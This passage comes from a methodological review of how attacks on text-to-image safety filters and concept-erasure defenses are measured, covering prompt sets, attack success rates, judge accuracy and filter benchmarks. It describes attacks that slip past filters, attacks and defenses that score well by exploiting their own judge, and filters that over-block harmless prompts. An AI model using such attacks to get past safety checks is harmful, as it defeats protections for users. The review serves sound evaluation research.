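| T2ISafety | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.639 |
| T2I-RiskyPrompt | 0.741 | 0.608 | 0.853 |

The third set is their own, which they built in six steps:

1. They gathered 12,251 prompts. Those for pornography, violence and disturbing content came from existing sets, including I2P. GPT-4o wrote prompts about copyrighted material from pictures of company logos and of Disney and Pokémon characters, and also wrote the prompts about illegal activities.
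2. Language models rewrote every prompt to make its meaning clearer.
3. They dropped prompts that were too similar to others in the set.
4. GPT-4o sorted the prompts into 14 subcategories, and people checked its choices.
5. They made four images from each prompt, two with Stable Diffusion 3 and two with FLUX. People then removed prompts whose images didn't show the intended content.
6. People wrote down which visible elements made each remaining prompt's images risky.

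This left 6,432 prompts. The fifth step used two models to select effective prompts, and both models were also in the comparison. That could have given the new set an unfair advantage, but it doesn't seem to have mattered much, since the new set's average on the other six models is 0.730, against 0.335 for I2P.

The rewriting in the second step probably helped, but it also made the prompts less like the ones people type. They are now clear, fluent descriptions that state the harm outright. This makes them good for testing whether a model will draw something, but they are probably easier for a prompt filter to catch than real requests.

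The effectiveness of a prompt set also depends on the model. In *InGuard* (2026), a group at Alibaba ran pornographic prompts from several sets through five recent models without defenses. I2P prompts produced pornographic images between 3% and 16% of the time. If a defense were tested with I2P on a model at the bottom of that range, a 3% rate of harmful images would not show that the defense had any effect.

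### Keeping some prompts and dropping others

Most testers use only part of a prompt set, commonly the prompts known to produce harmful images. *Six-CD* (2024), a benchmark for concept removal, argues that testing on ineffective prompts is meaningless because they mostly produce harmless images anyway. *InGuard* reports keeping a prompt only if at least four of five images are unsafe. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) uses 220 I2P prompts from a collection whose images had already been flagged.

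A prompt that produces a harmful image 30% of the time would pass a single-image check 30% of the time, but would pass a check that requires at least four harmful images out of five only 3% of the time. Under either check, some prompts pass by luck, so the tester should measure effectiveness on new images, as with prompts that an attack has found by searching.

Testers can also select prompts by score. I2P includes an estimate of how often each prompt produces inappropriate images, so testers can easily keep only the prompts most likely to do so. In *Empty SPACE*, Novello and Tonello (2026) call I2P the most popular set for testing nudity, but use only 142 of its prompts (3%). They also note that every target prompt in MMA-Diffusion's set scored above 0.99 for unsafe content.

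*AutoPrompt* (2025), which introduces an automated attack, instead keeps only I2P prompts that produce nothing unsafe on the *defended* model. Because the unaltered prompt has already failed, any later success must come from the attack or from random variation between generated images. But this selection also removes the requests that the defense handles worst.

Suppose a tester has 100 requests and one defense:

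- 50 requests never give a harmful image, with or without the defense or the attack.
- 30 give one on the original model, but the defense stops them. The attack gets 12 of these through.
- 20 give one even with the defense on, and still do so under attack.

The same attack on the same defense can then have any of these success rates:

| Requests kept | Number | Successes under attack | ASR | Successes with no attack |
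|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 32 | 32% | 20% |
| Those that work on the original model | 50 | 32 | 64% | 40% |
| Those that fail on the defended model | 80 | 12 | 15% | 0% |
| Those that meet both conditions | 30 | 12 | 40% | 0% |

The 64% and the 15% are both correct, but they measure different things. The first is the share of requests the model can fulfill that end in a harmful image. The second is the share of failed requests that succeed with the attack, and it is low partly because 50 of the 80 could never have worked. The last row is the fairest measure of what the attack adds, but it leaves out the 20 requests that succeeded without an attack.

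Published results differ just as much between prompt sets. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested concept erasure methods for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on three sets of adversarial prompts. For the method UCE, the ASR was 75.5% on prompts from MMA-Diffusion, 33.1% on prompts from an attack called P4D and 21.5% on prompts from Ring-A-Bell. Another method, ESD, did much better than UCE on the MMA-Diffusion prompts (45.6%) but slightly worse on the Ring-A-Bell prompts (26.2%), so which of the two looks stronger depends on the prompts used. Part of the gap between the sets comes from the nudity detector, which used a lower threshold for MMA-Diffusion's prompts and so flagged more images.

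### The no-attack baseline

The last column of the worked example is the no-attack baseline, the rate at which unaltered requests succeed against the defended system. Without it, a reader can't tell an effective attack from a weak defense.

*To Generate or Not?* (2023), which introduced the attack UnlearnDiffAtk, reports this baseline for several erasure methods, including ESD, UCE and Forget-Me-Not (FMN). Each test used 50 prompts, and a classifier decided whether the erased style or object had come back. If $b$ is the baseline, the share of blocked prompts that the attack unlocks is

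$$u = \frac{\text{ASR} - b}{1 - b}$$

This assumes that the attack never spoils a prompt that already worked, which fits the paper's way of counting. The last column below applies the formula to its figures:

| Erased concept | Method | No attack ($b$) | ASR | Blocked prompts unlocked ($u$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | ESD | 2% | 32% | 31% |
| Van Gogh's style | UCE | 62% | 94% | 84% |
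| Churches | ESD | 14% | 60% | 53% |
| Churches | FMN | 52% | 96% | 92% |

About two-thirds of the 94% success rate against UCE required no attack, since asking for a Van Gogh painting worked 31 times out of 50. For ESD, nearly all of the 32% came from the attack. UCE is the weaker defense with or without those 31 prompts, though the 84% success rate without them is based on only 19 blocked prompts.

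When unaltered prompts succeed this often, the ASR mostly reflects how little the defense does. Attacks also become hard to compare, since two that both start from 62% will probably both end up near 100%. P4D reached 98% on the same UCE test, and a difference of two prompts in 50 is almost no evidence of which attack is better.

Some studies test only ready-made adversarial prompts, with no unaltered versions for comparison. They need a different baseline, the rate at which the same prompts work on a model with no defense. Farashah and colleagues include this baseline, and by that comparison a defense called SAFREE worked about equally well on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3.5. SAFREE reduced the average ASR from 92.6% to 55.6% on version 1.4 and from 42.8% to 25.1% on version 3.5, so about 60% of the harmful images remained in both cases. Without the baseline, the lower ASR on version 3.5 could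 be mistaken for a stronger effect of SAFREE, when the prompts worked less well on that model even with no defense.

Old adversarial prompts can fail almost completely on newer models. MMA-Diffusion's prompts succeeded 93.2% of the time on undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4, but *InGuard* found that they produced pornographic images only 1.24% of the time on a recent FLUX.2 model. The two studies used different judges, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. A defense for FLUX.2 could therefore have an ASR of about 1% on these prompts without blocking anything.

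### Which kinds of harm the prompts cover

Most tests cover nudity and violence. *AutoPrompt* calls these the widely used concepts for attacking image generators, and Zhang and colleagues say they focus on sexual and violent content because earlier attack studies did. Copyright, politics and illegal activity get much less attention.

Copyright is hard to test partly because it is hard to judge. Jin and colleagues found 1,651 copyright cases in I2P, more than in any other harmful category, but left copyright out of their own 400-prompt attack test because people could not easily verify the detector's decisions. *InGuard* instead names five controlled characters, such as Elsa and SpongeBob, and checks whether they appear. This is easier to judge, but blocking five characters is a much narrower problem than copyright.

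A model's results for one kind of harm are a poor guide to its results for another. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* tested the model PixArt-alpha with two tries per request and no added defense, and found that requests for explicit pornography succeeded 20.8% of the time, while requests for terrifying images succeeded 94.6% of the time. A test of nudity alone would have made PixArt-alpha look like one of the safest models available. The paper suggests that its developers suppressed pornography in the model and did little about other content.

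The performance of attacks and defenses also depends on the category of harm. In *AutoPrompt*, a prompt generator trained for nudity or violence did poorly on other concepts. *When Safety Collides* (2026) reports that protection gets worse when a safeguard is set for a different category of harm from the one in the prompt. An image filter that removes most pornography may let nearly every logo through.

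An overall ASR hides these differences, and its value depends on how many prompts each category contributes. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* uses 647 test prompts, with 100 for each category except hate, which has 47 because the rest were already in the training set. If the defense failed on every hate prompt and no others, the overall ASR would be only 7%.

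## How generated images are judged harmful

The judge $J$ decides which released images count toward the ASR. Researchers use anything from a small nudity detector to a panel of people, and the same images can score 100% with one judge and 0% with another.

### The usual judges

Studies of image generators mostly use five kinds of judge.

NudeNet is an object detector that draws a box around each body part it finds and gives it a label, such as "exposed female breast", and a confidence score. The tester decides which labels count and how high the score has to be. *Mind the Trojan Horse* (Chen, Dong and Xie, 2025) classified an image as sexual if NudeNet found any of five exposed parts. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026), which introduces a method for suppressing concepts, set the confidence threshold at 0.6 and counted detections instead of images. The method cut detections on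 the I2P prompts from 612 to 105. One image can show several exposed parts, so these totals can't be converted into an ASR.

Evaluations also use Stable Diffusion's built-in image filter, the safety checker, to judge images. It uses CLIP to compare each image with 17 concepts, nearly all of which are words for nudity or sex.

Q16 also uses CLIP embeddings, but it checks for inappropriate content of any kind, including violence and hate. Konovalova and colleagues used it for all seven I2P categories.

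Testers can give a multimodal language model, such as GPT-4o or Gemini, a generated image and a written description of what counts as a violation, and the model returns a verdict or a score. They can change the definition of harm by rewriting the description.

People are the standard against which researchers check the other judges. They are slow and expensive, and they often disagree.

Even judges that are supposed to detect the same thing can rank sets of images in opposite orders. Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *From Seed to Harvest*, had language models write adversarial prompts with different kinds of guidance. They then scored the images with three classifiers:

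| Source of the prompts | NudeNet | Safety checker | Q16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.1% | 15.4% | 18.4% |
| Models given a human example | 40.0% | 3.0% | 16.7% |
| Models given a description of a strategy | 51.4% | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| Models given both | 30.8% | 36.3% | 11.7% |

NudeNet flagged the most images in the third set and the fewest in the fourth, while the safety checker did the reverse. In the fourth set, NudeNet flagged 31% of the images generated from hate prompts, almost as high as the 36% for sexual prompts, which suggests that many of its detections were not of nudity. Human labels are needed to determine which classifier was right.

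### Checking the judges against people

*RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) introduces an automated attack on commercial generators. Members of the research team sorted about 1,300 generated images into three groups: no or weak violation, borderline, and explicit violation. Only explicit violations counted as positive, so a judge that flagged a borderline image was marked wrong.

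Three rates describe a judge's mistakes:

- Recall, $r$, is the share of harmful images that the judge flags. The false-negative rate is $1 - r$.
- The false-positive rate, $f$, is the share of harmless images that the judge flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged images that are really harmful.

The DALL·E 3 set for nudity had 189 images, 53 of them explicit. The counts in this table are approximate because they are calculated from the precision and recall reported in the paper. CLIP-NSFW is another classifier that uses CLIP embeddings, and InternVL2 is an open multimodal language model.

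| Judge | Explicit images flagged (of 53) | Other images flagged (of 136) | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 4 | 2 | 8% | 1% | 67% |
| Safety checker | 6 | 4 | 11% | 3% | 60% |
| CLIP-NSFW | 6 | 18 | 11% | 13% | 25% |
| Q16 | 30 | 81 | 57% | 60% | 27% |
| InternVL2 | 42 | 78 | 79% | 57% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37 | 18 | 70% | 13% | 67% |

NudeNet missed 49 of the 53 explicit images in this set. InternVL2 found most of them, but it also flagged more than half of the non-explicit images. Q16 and CLIP-NSFW were no more likely to flag an explicit image than a non-explicit one.

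Precision alone would not show this. Since 28% of the images were explicit, a judge that flagged everything would have a precision of 28%, about the same as Q16's. One detector in the study, from an earlier attack called ART, flagged all 189 images.

Gemini did best, but the comparison favors it. Kharlapenko and colleagues wrote its criteria, revised them after looking at its mistakes in pilot runs, and used human labels to help choose its threshold of 0.7 (on a scale from 0 to 1). The other judges kept the thresholds from earlier papers. The team also labeled extra images from the top of Gemini's score range. Explicit images that Gemini scored low are therefore underrepresented, which makes its recall look better than it is.

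The extra high-scoring images also include many near misses, which are harder to judge than ordinary output. The false-positive rates in the table are therefore probably higher than they would be for a typical batch of images.

The threshold matters as much as the model. On a slightly different set of 177 DALL·E 3 images, raising Gemini's threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 increased its precision from 59% to 100% but cut its recall from 77% to 9%. At 0.8, Gemini missed about as much nudity as NudeNet did.

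Other multimodal models balanced precision and recall differently. On 582 images of sexual content from three systems, scored with a threshold of 0.7, GPT-5.4 had a precision of 80% and a recall of 67%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 98% of the time when it flagged an image, but it found only 30% of the explicit ones. GPT-4.1 refused to judge 242 of the images. Counting such refusals as "harmless" verdicts makes the reported ASR too low.

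On DALL·E 3, Gemini did worse on other kinds of harm than on nudity. Kharlapenko and colleagues labeled 433 DALL·E 3 images for hate, self-injury, suicide and graphic violence. Gemini's precision was 49% and its recall 69%, so about half of the images it flagged were not explicit violations according to the annotators. For suicide, it found only 37% of the violations. InternVL2 and Q16 found every image of graphic violence, but only about a quarter of the images they flagged for it were correct. On images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2, however, all three judges had higher F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for self-injury than for nudity. More than half of those self-injury images were explicit violations, which by itself raises precision.

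### How far people agree

Some of these apparent mistakes reflect uncertainty about the right answer. Researchers measure agreement between annotators with kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ is the rate expected if everyone assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If chance alone would produce agreement on half the images, a kappa of 0.5 corresponds to agreement on 75%.

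For nudity, Kharlapenko and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.46 to 0.57, depending on the system that made the images. Kappa was lower for the other categories, at 0.38 for self-injury, 0.37 for graphic violence, 0.34 for suicide and 0.24 for hate. These figures cover all three labels, so they include disagreements about whether an image was borderline or explicit, the distinction that decides whether it counts as a success.

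The annotators had no examples and almost no instructions, whereas Gemini had detailed criteria. Some of Gemini's "errors" may therefore come from a stricter or looser definition of harm than the annotators used. Giving annotators detailed instructions would probably increase agreement, but the labels would then depend more on who wrote the instructions.

Context makes harm other than nudity even harder to judge. A red liquid may look like blood, while the objects around it suggest something harmless. Annotators agreed so little on hate (a kappa of 0.24) that a different group could easily have led to a very different precision for Gemini. Kharlapenko and colleagues compare attacks only on nudity, partly for this reason.

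### Rescoring earlier attacks

The choice of judge had a huge effect on the results of three earlier attacks. Curiosity, FGPI and RPG-RT all train a language model to write adversarial prompts, using a judge's verdicts as the reward. Kharlapenko and colleagues ran each attack with the kind of judge it normally uses and then scored the same output with Gemini:

| Attack | Target | Success with the usual judge | Success with Gemini |
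|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | FLUX.2 with a lenient filter | 100% | 0% |
| FGPI | FLUX.2 with a lenient filter | 73.3% (55 of 75 prompts) | 6.7% (5 of 75 prompts) |
| RPG-RT | DALL·E 3 | 52% (17 of 33 prompts) | 0.3% (3 of 990 images) |

FGPI gives the cleanest comparison because both rates are based on the same 75 prompts. In the RPG-RT row, the first rate is based on prompts and the second on images, which exaggerates the drop. The three images came from at most three of the 33 prompts, so the share of successful prompts fell from 52% to 9% or less. Curiosity's rate of zero would be the same with any denominator.

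FGPI's code was not public, so the team wrote its own version from the published description. The original might have produced more harmful images. But both judges scored the same output, so a flaw in the reimplementation would not by itself explain the gap between them.

Gemini's mistakes can't explain the gap either. It missed about 30% of the explicit images in the DALL·E 3 set, so FGPI's true rate could be somewhat above 6.7%. The true rate could also be lower, since some of the five successes may be false alarms. These adjustments are rough because the published calibration covers commercial systems and not FLUX.2. Even so, Gemini would have to be missing more than nine in ten harmful images for the true rate to be 73.3%.

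### Why a judge's accuracy depends on the images

Other studies found the same classifiers much more reliable. Chen and colleagues reported false-negative rates of 4.4% to 14.4% for NudeNet and 3.2% to 6.4% for Stable Diffusion's safety checker. False-positive rates were at most 0.8% for NudeNet and 5.6% for the safety checker. If the false-negative rates are percentages of the images that were actually sexual, NudeNet's recall was 86% to 96%, compared with 8% on DALL·E 3.

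(Every one of these rates is a multiple of 0.4%, as it would be for counts out of 250 images. If the 250 included harmless images, the share of sexual images that NudeNet missed was higher than the stated rate.)

The difference probably comes from the images. Chen and colleagues attacked open models, including Stable Diffusion, fitted with an add-on that lets the prompt include an image. Their attack steered the models toward a sexual image. They used the safety checker only to score the results, not to block them, so the results would have included plenty of obvious nudity for NudeNet to detect.

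The images in *RISE* came from commercial systems that had already blocked whatever their filters detected. The remaining nudity was hard for detectors to identify, and a judge that resembles the system's filter will tend to miss it too. Results from Leonardo.ai, a commercial service that let much more nudity through, support this explanation. With the same annotators and labeling rules, NudeNet's recall there was 55% and its precision was 88%.

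Chen and colleagues also found that NudeNet often missed small or badly drawn body parts. The safety checker tended to pass sexual images with complex scenes, and the team suggests that abstract-looking pictures caused its false alarms.

Changing an attack can change the judge's accuracy as well as the images. When Chen and colleagues increased the influence of the image prompt from 0.75 to 1.0 in one test, the share of images flagged by the safety checker rose from 82.7% to 85.5%, but the share flagged by NudeNet fell from 50.7% to 40.2%. They attribute declines like this to worse image quality, which made body parts harder to detect. Someone who looked only at NudeNet's results would conclude that the stronger setting was less effective.

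Multimodal judges have also done well in some tests. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) found 92.5% agreement between GPT-4o and three human volunteers, with a kappa of 0.85. But GPT-4o had to decide whether an image contained harmful writing, such as a fraudulent notice. Once a model has read the words, this is mostly a judgment about text, so the result is weak evidence of how well GPT-4o recognizes nudity or gore.

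Agreement rates also depend on the share of images that are harmful. The two figures together imply a chance agreement of 50%, which would happen if about half the images were harmful. If only 2% were harmful, a judge that always answered "harmless" would agree with people 98% of the time and have a kappa of 0.

Jin and colleagues tested five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5. People agreed that 100 of the 105 images GPT-4o had judged harmful were harmful, a precision of 95%, which is far higher than Gemini's in *RISE*. They checked only those 105 images, so the test doesn't measure GPT-4o's recall.

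### Correcting for the judge's errors

If a tester knows a judge's recall and false-positive rate on images similar to those being tested, they can estimate the true rate of harmful images from the observed rate. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests.

Suppose that a share $t$ of the images is really harmful. The judge flags a share $r$ of those and a share $f$ of the rest, so the observed rate $o$ is

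$$o = r\,t + f\,(1 - t)$$

Solving for $t$ gives

$$t = \frac{o - f}{r - f}$$

The formula applies to the images the judge sees. If the system blocks some prompts, the tester should first correct the rate among released images and then multiply it by the bypass rate.

If 20 of 1,000 images (2%) are explicit and Gemini's rates are the same as on the DALL·E 3 set, it flags 14 of the explicit images and about 130 of the other 980. The observed rate is then 14%, seven times the true rate. If 600 of the images (60%) are explicit, Gemini flags about 419 of them and 53 of the other 400, so the observed rate is 47%, lower than the true rate.

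The same calculation for other judges gives:

| Judge and images | Recall | False-positive rate | Observed if the true rate is 2% | Observed if the true rate is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini on the DALL·E 3 set | 69.8% | 13.2% | 14% | 47% |
| InternVL2 on the DALL·E 3 set | 79.2% | 57.4% | 58% | 70% |
| NudeNet on the DALL·E 3 set | 7.5% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 5.1% |
| NudeNet on obvious nudity (illustrative) | 90.0% | 0.5% | 2.3% | 54% |

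False positives cause most of the error when harmful images are rare, because there are many harmless images to flag by mistake, while recall matters more when harmful images are common. Together, both effects make strong and weak attacks look more alike. A thirtyfold difference in true rates, from 2% to 60%, shrinks to about threefold with Gemini and almost disappears with InternVL2.

If 2% of images were harmful, NudeNet would flag 1.6%, but the two rates would be close only by coincidence, because about 14 of the 16 images it flagged in every 1,000 would be harmless.

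Because the *RISE* sample includes near misses, these false-positive rates, including Gemini's 14%, are probably higher than they would be on ordinary output. But if 2% of images are actually harmful, even a 2% false-positive rate would roughly double the measured rate.

The correction becomes unreliable when recall and the false-positive rate are close, because it divides by the difference between them. An error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of about 1.8 points for Gemini, but more than 16 points for NudeNet on the DALL·E 3 set. NudeNet's recall is also uncertain, since it comes from 4 detections in 53 images and has a 95% interval of about 3% to 18%. An observed rate of 5.1% could then mean a true rate anywhere from 22% up. No useful correction is possible for Q16, which flagged explicit images slightly less often than other images.

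Precision changes with the true rate of harmful images. With the recall and false-positive rate in the table, Gemini's precision would be 10% at a true rate of 2% and 89% at a true rate of 60%. Precision measured on one set of images therefore can't be applied to a set with a different share of harmful ones.

Kharlapenko and colleagues correct for Gemini's false alarms by measuring its precision separately for each system and category, then multiplying the observed rate by that precision. This doesn't add back the violations that Gemini missed. For suicide on DALL·E 3, multiplying by the precision of 47% reduced the rate from 21.4% to 10.1%. Also dividing by the recall of 37% would give about 27%, which is higher than the original figure. That estimate is rough because precision and recall describe single images, while the rate describes prompts with three images each. Human review also misses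 violations if people look only at the images that a classifier has flagged.

Errors also add up when a test generates several images per prompt. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless images, and its mistakes are independent, then a prompt that produces eight harmless images has a $1 - 0.98^8 \approx 15\%$ chance of counting as a success. An ASR-8 can therefore be well above zero even if the attack never works.

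A judge's errors don't always cancel out in comparisons, either. Suppose two models both produce nudity 60% of the time, but NudeNet misses 4.4% of it on one and 14.4% on the other, which are rates within the range Chen and colleagues found. With no false positives, the observed rates would be 57% and 51%, a six-point gap caused entirely by NudeNet's errors.

### When the judge also guides the defense or the attack

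A judge's error rates can change when a defense or an attack uses that judge to choose its outputs. In the simplest case, the image filter and the judge are the same classifier with the same threshold. The filter then withholds every image the judge would flag, so the ASR is zero no matter how much harmful material gets through.

*Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Na, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same detector, NudeNet, both to steer generation away from nudity and to judge the finished images. During generation, the defense predicts what the finished image will look like, gives the prediction a safety score, and adjusts the prompt's embedding to improve that score. For nudity, the score improves as NudeNet becomes less confident that the predicted image contains nudity.

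The new defense uses NudeNet as a guide, so it can improve its result either by removing nudity or by drawing it in a way that NudeNet doesn't recognize. NudeNet's verdict doesn't show which happened. On Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts, NudeNet found no nudity in 79% to 92% of the new defense's images, depending on its settings, compared with 76% for SLD and 36% for SAFREE. SLD and SAFREE don't use NudeNet as a guide, so the comparison favors the new defense by an unknown amount.

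Na and colleagues cross-checked their results with two other judges, an image classifier from the company Falcons.ai for nudity and Q16 for violence. A second judge is useful to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. Q16 is a questionable choice because it uses CLIP, which also produces the defense's safety score for violence. Their main judge for violence, GPT-4o, is more independent. With the defense at its strongest reported setting on the model SDXL, the share of images that GPT-4o classified as safe rose from 4% to 77%. This is better evidence that the defense removes harmful content than any score from NudeNet. For nudity, the most direct check would be for people to label a sample of the images that NudeNet passed.

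An attack can benefit from harmless images that the judge flags, just as a defense guided by its own judge benefits from harmful images that the judge misses. Curiosity's score of 100% came from a Falcons.ai classifier that also supplied its reward during training. The attack had learned to produce images that this classifier labeled explicit, but Gemini flagged none of them.

When Kharlapenko and colleagues retrained the attacks using Gemini to provide the reward, Curiosity's success rate on FLUX.2 rose from 0% to 13.0% of images, and FGPI's rose from 2.9% to 8.3%. The better reward seems to have produced better attacks. But Gemini also scored the images, so part of the improvement may come from attacks exploiting Gemini's mistakes.

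Their own attack carries the same risk, since it also searches for prompts that Gemini scores highly. To test whether other models would judge the images similarly, the team compared Gemini's verdicts with those of six other multimodal models on the 582 labeled images and found 75% to 84% agreement. But models can make the same mistakes, so the paper's main results for nudity count only images that people confirmed. In the final stage of the attack on DALL·E 3, Gemini classified 24.4% of prompts as successes, while people confirmed only 13.3%.

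## Testing prompt filters and image filters

A classifier that flags a harmless image distorts a research result when used as a judge, but when used as a filter it refuses a user who asked for nothing wrong. The attack success rate (ASR) doesn't measure these refusals because it covers only attempts to get prohibited images. A system that refused every request would have an ASR of zero, so a test of a filter must also include harmless requests.

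### How the filters decide

Checking a prompt against a keyword list takes about a millisecond, and the developer can always see why a prompt was blocked. But the check doesn't account for context, so it blocks harmless uses of a listed word and misses harmful requests phrased in other words.

A text classifier is a neural network trained on prompts labeled harmful or harmless. It gives each prompt $p$ a score $s(p)$, and the filter blocks the prompt if $s(p) \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold the developer chooses. Many of these classifiers are small models derived from BERT, an early language model, and take a few hundredths of a second per prompt.

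Other filters compare the prompt with a list of banned concepts. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) gives the general form. An encoder $f$ turns the prompt and each concept $c$ into vectors, and the filter computes their cosine similarity,

$$S(p, c) = \langle f(p), f(c) \rangle$$

A similarity-based prompt filter blocks a prompt if its similarity to any prohibited concept reaches a threshold. The paper argues that such filters are easy to attack, because an adversarial prompt only has to score slightly below the threshold while keeping its meaning.

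Latent Guard and GuardT2I are filters designed to catch adversarial prompts. Both use the output of the image model's text encoder, which steers the picture however strange the wording. Latent Guard adds a trained layer that places a prompt close to any banned concept it contains. Its training data pairs harmful prompts with similar harmless ones. GuardT2I uses a language model to translate the encoder's output back into ordinary text. It blocks the prompt if that text contains banned words or differs too much from what the user typed.

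A language-model guard checks the prompt against a written policy. Jin and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a policy listing nine kinds of prohibited content and asked for a one-word verdict, safe or unsafe. A developer can change what such a guard blocks by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

Image filters work in similar ways to prompt filters. Stable Diffusion's safety checker has a separate threshold for each banned concept. The Multihead Detector runs several small classifiers on the image's CLIP embedding, one for each kind of harm. A multimodal language model can apply a written policy to images as well as prompts.

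A filter can also inspect the picture before it is finished. *InGuard* estimates the final image about halfway through denoising and stops generation if a classifier flags the estimate. This saves 50% to 56% of the denoising steps for blocked requests, and the classifier's average F1 score is only 0.3 to 1.7 points lower than that of a classifier run on the finished image.

### Two ways to test a filter

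Researchers can test a filter as a classifier by giving it prompts or images that people have labeled and counting its mistakes. The main results are again recall and the false-positive rate, but for blocking instead of flagging.

Many papers also report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect filter has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. The AUROC does not depend on where the developer sets the threshold.

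Researchers can also attach the filter to an image generator, attack the whole system and measure the attack success rate (ASR). High recall when the filter is tested alone doesn't guarantee a low ASR, because an attacker chooses which prompts to send. Suppose a filter has a recall of 99%. If an attacker tried 100 variants of a request, and each had an independent 1% chance of passing, there would be a 63% chance that at least one passed.

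A classifier test of a prompt filter labels the prompt, while the attack success rate (ASR) depends on the generated image. An adversarial prompt that passes the filter but produces a harmless landscape therefore counts as a miss in the classifier test and as a failed attack in the ASR.

### Prompt filters on labeled data

Jin and colleagues ran the broadest classifier test of prompt filters, as part of JailbreakDiffBench. They used 10,000 harmless prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' prompts, and 3,750 harmful ones from sources including I2P, 4chan, Discord and Reddit. They added 2,000 ready-made adversarial prompts from MMA-Diffusion, half of them cleaned of non-dictionary words. Recall in this table covers all 5,750 harmful and adversarial prompts:

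| Filter | Type | Recall | False-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-Word-Matcher | Keyword list | 15.6% | 1.6% | 0.57 |
| NSFW-Text-Classifier | Text classifier | 83.5% | 14.6% | 0.92 |
| DistilBERT checker | Text classifier | 63.5% | 2.2% | 0.88 |
| Azure | Commercial service | 32.4% | 0.2% | 0.78 |
| Google | Commercial service | 75.9% | 9.6% | 0.91 |
| OpenAI moderation | Commercial service | 43.8% | 0.1% | 0.93 |
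| Llama Guard 3 | Language model | 0% | 0% | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Language model | 84.0% | 13.8% | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o-mini with examples | Language model | 76.6% | 6.7% | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o | Language model | 90.8% | 54.8% | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o with examples | Language model | 86.7% | 28.7% | 0.79 |

GPT-4o caught more harmful prompts than any other filter, but it also blocked more than half of the harmless ones. OpenAI's moderation tool blocked almost no harmless prompts but missed more than half of the harmful ones.

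Part of this contrast comes from different definitions of harm. The policy given to GPT-4o also prohibits copyrighted characters and any reference to a famous person, both of which are common in ordinary image prompts. The policy can't fully explain the contrast, since GPT-4o-mini received the same one and blocked only 13.8% of the harmless prompts. OpenAI's moderation tool has no category for copyright or disinformation, and it caught 5% of the copyright prompts and 16% of the disinformation prompts, compared with 70% of the sexual ones.

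Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is a poor summary of these results. Harmless prompts make up 63.5% of the set, so a filter that blocked nothing would be 63.5% accurate, which is higher than GPT-4o's 61.8%.

The Llama Guard row probably contains an error. A recall of exactly zero on 5,750 harmful prompts is hard to believe for a model built for moderation. The paper also gives Llama Guard's accuracy as 68.1%, but a filter that blocks nothing should score 63.5% on this set.

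The adversarial prompts turned out to be easier to catch than the ordinary harmful ones. Using the paper's recall for each group of prompts, and assuming equal numbers of original and cleaned adversarial prompts, the two kinds compare as follows:

| Filter | Recall on ordinary harmful prompts | Recall on MMA-Diffusion prompts |
|---|---|---|
| NSFW-Word-Matcher | 17% | 13% |
| NSFW-Text-Classifier | 77% | 96% |
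| OpenAI moderation | 30% | 70% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 93% |

Adding adversarial prompts to the test raised the recall of every filter except the keyword list. Jin and colleagues take the high scores on these prompts as a sign of robust resistance to jailbreaks, but the scores only show how well a filter recognizes one older attack. The prompts came from a published set, and nobody had tuned them against these filters.

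### Image filters on labeled data

For the image test, Jin and colleagues used ten models to generate 10,000 images from harmless prompts and 10,000 from harmful ones. After human annotation, they kept 6,000 harmless and 5,439 harmful images.

| Image filter | Recall | False-positive rate | AUROC | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 41.0% | 6.4% | 0.77 | 0.14 s |
| Multihead Detector | 53.5% | 4.2% | 0.87 | 0.20 s |
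| Fine-tuned Multihead Detector | 54.7% | 5.8% | 0.88 | 0.21 s |
| Azure | 21.4% | 0.1% | 0.70 | – |
| OpenAI moderation | 4.0% | 0.3% | 0.50 | – |
| LlavaGuard | 44.9% | 4.1% | 0.70 | 12.6 s |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 2.9% | 0.92 | – |

GPT-4o did far better than the rest. It had an advantage because its instructions listed nearly the same harm categories the annotators used, while Q16 and the commercial services applied their own definitions. OpenAI's moderation tool, which had the best AUROC on prompts, did no better than chance on images.

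GPT-4o also blocked far fewer harmless images (2.9%) than harmless prompts (54.8%). One reason may be that it can see a finished image but has to guess what a prompt will produce. Its policy for images also left out copyright. The image set was probably easier too. The harmless images came from prompts that DiffusionDB ranked as least harmful, and the team dropped 40% of the images after annotation. If the dropped images included most of the borderline cases, the false-positive rate on real output would be higher.

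### The same filters under attack

Jin and colleagues' attack test, described earlier, used two of these filters, GPT-4o-mini on the prompt and the Multihead Detector on the image. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 57% of DACA's prompts passed both, so GPT-4o-mini blocked at most 43% of them, but it caught 84% of the harmful prompts in the classifier test. The two tests may not have used exactly the same GPT-4o-mini filter, since the benchmark's supplement lists separate instructions for the attack test.

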